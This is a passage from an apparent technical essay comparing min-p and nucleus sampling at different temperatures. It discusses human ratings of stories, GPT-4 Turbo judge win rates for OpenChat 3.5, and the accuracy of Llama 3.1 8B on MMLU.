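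A more informative study would use many prompts and a fresh text for every rater, so that the results reflect the sampler rather than a few particular stories. It would also need to cover several tasks. All of the min-p ratings are for stories, where readers may welcome surprise, so we can infer little from them about summaries or advice.

### Do raters prefer higher temperatures?

Tan and colleagues found that replies from an aligned Llama 2 model had higher reward at higher temperatures. The first min-p study gives this finding only limited support. When temperature rose from 1 to 2, quality rose in three of the six rows and fell in the other three, mostly by small amounts. From 1 to 3, quality fell in every row except min-p at 0.2, where it rose from 7.06 to 7.74. A strict threshold removes most of the unlikely tokens, so raising the temperature mainly evens out the probabilities of the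 good ones.

The ranges of the two studies barely overlap, since Tan and colleagues used temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Raters could prefer 1 to 0.5 and still dislike 3. A comparison that Nguyen and colleagues made with a model as the judge covers more of the same range. GPT-4 Turbo compared stories by OpenChat 3.5, a small open chat model, with stories from plain sampling at a temperature of 1. These are the shares of comparisons that each setting won:

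| Truncation | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p, 0.1 | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| Min-p, 0.02 | 50.4% | 44.8% |
| Nucleus, π = 0.9 | 50.1% | 2.1% |

The margin of error is about 3.7 points, but larger for the last figure, which comes from only 97 comparisons. A second run of min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 1.5 won 52.9%, so the 56.5% was probably a little high by chance. The effect of raising the temperature seems to depend on truncation. A higher temperature helped slightly or did no harm under the strictest rule, and it did more harm as the rules kept more low-probability tokens.

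This pattern is hard to reconcile with the results of Tan and colleagues, whose adaptors included nucleus sampling at π = 0.9. The models, prompts and judges differ. The adaptor that ruined OpenChat's stories at 1.5 may have left the Llama 2 replies readable, or the replies may have got worse without the reward model scoring them lower.

By contrast, on MMLU, where questions have a right answer, every model compared was less accurate at a temperature of 1 than at 0.6, with or without nucleus sampling. The accuracy of aligned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.5% to 50.5% without nucleus sampling and from 63.0% to 57.5% with it at π = 0.9. A person asking this model a science question would be better off with the lower temperature, regardless of how a reward model scored the style.
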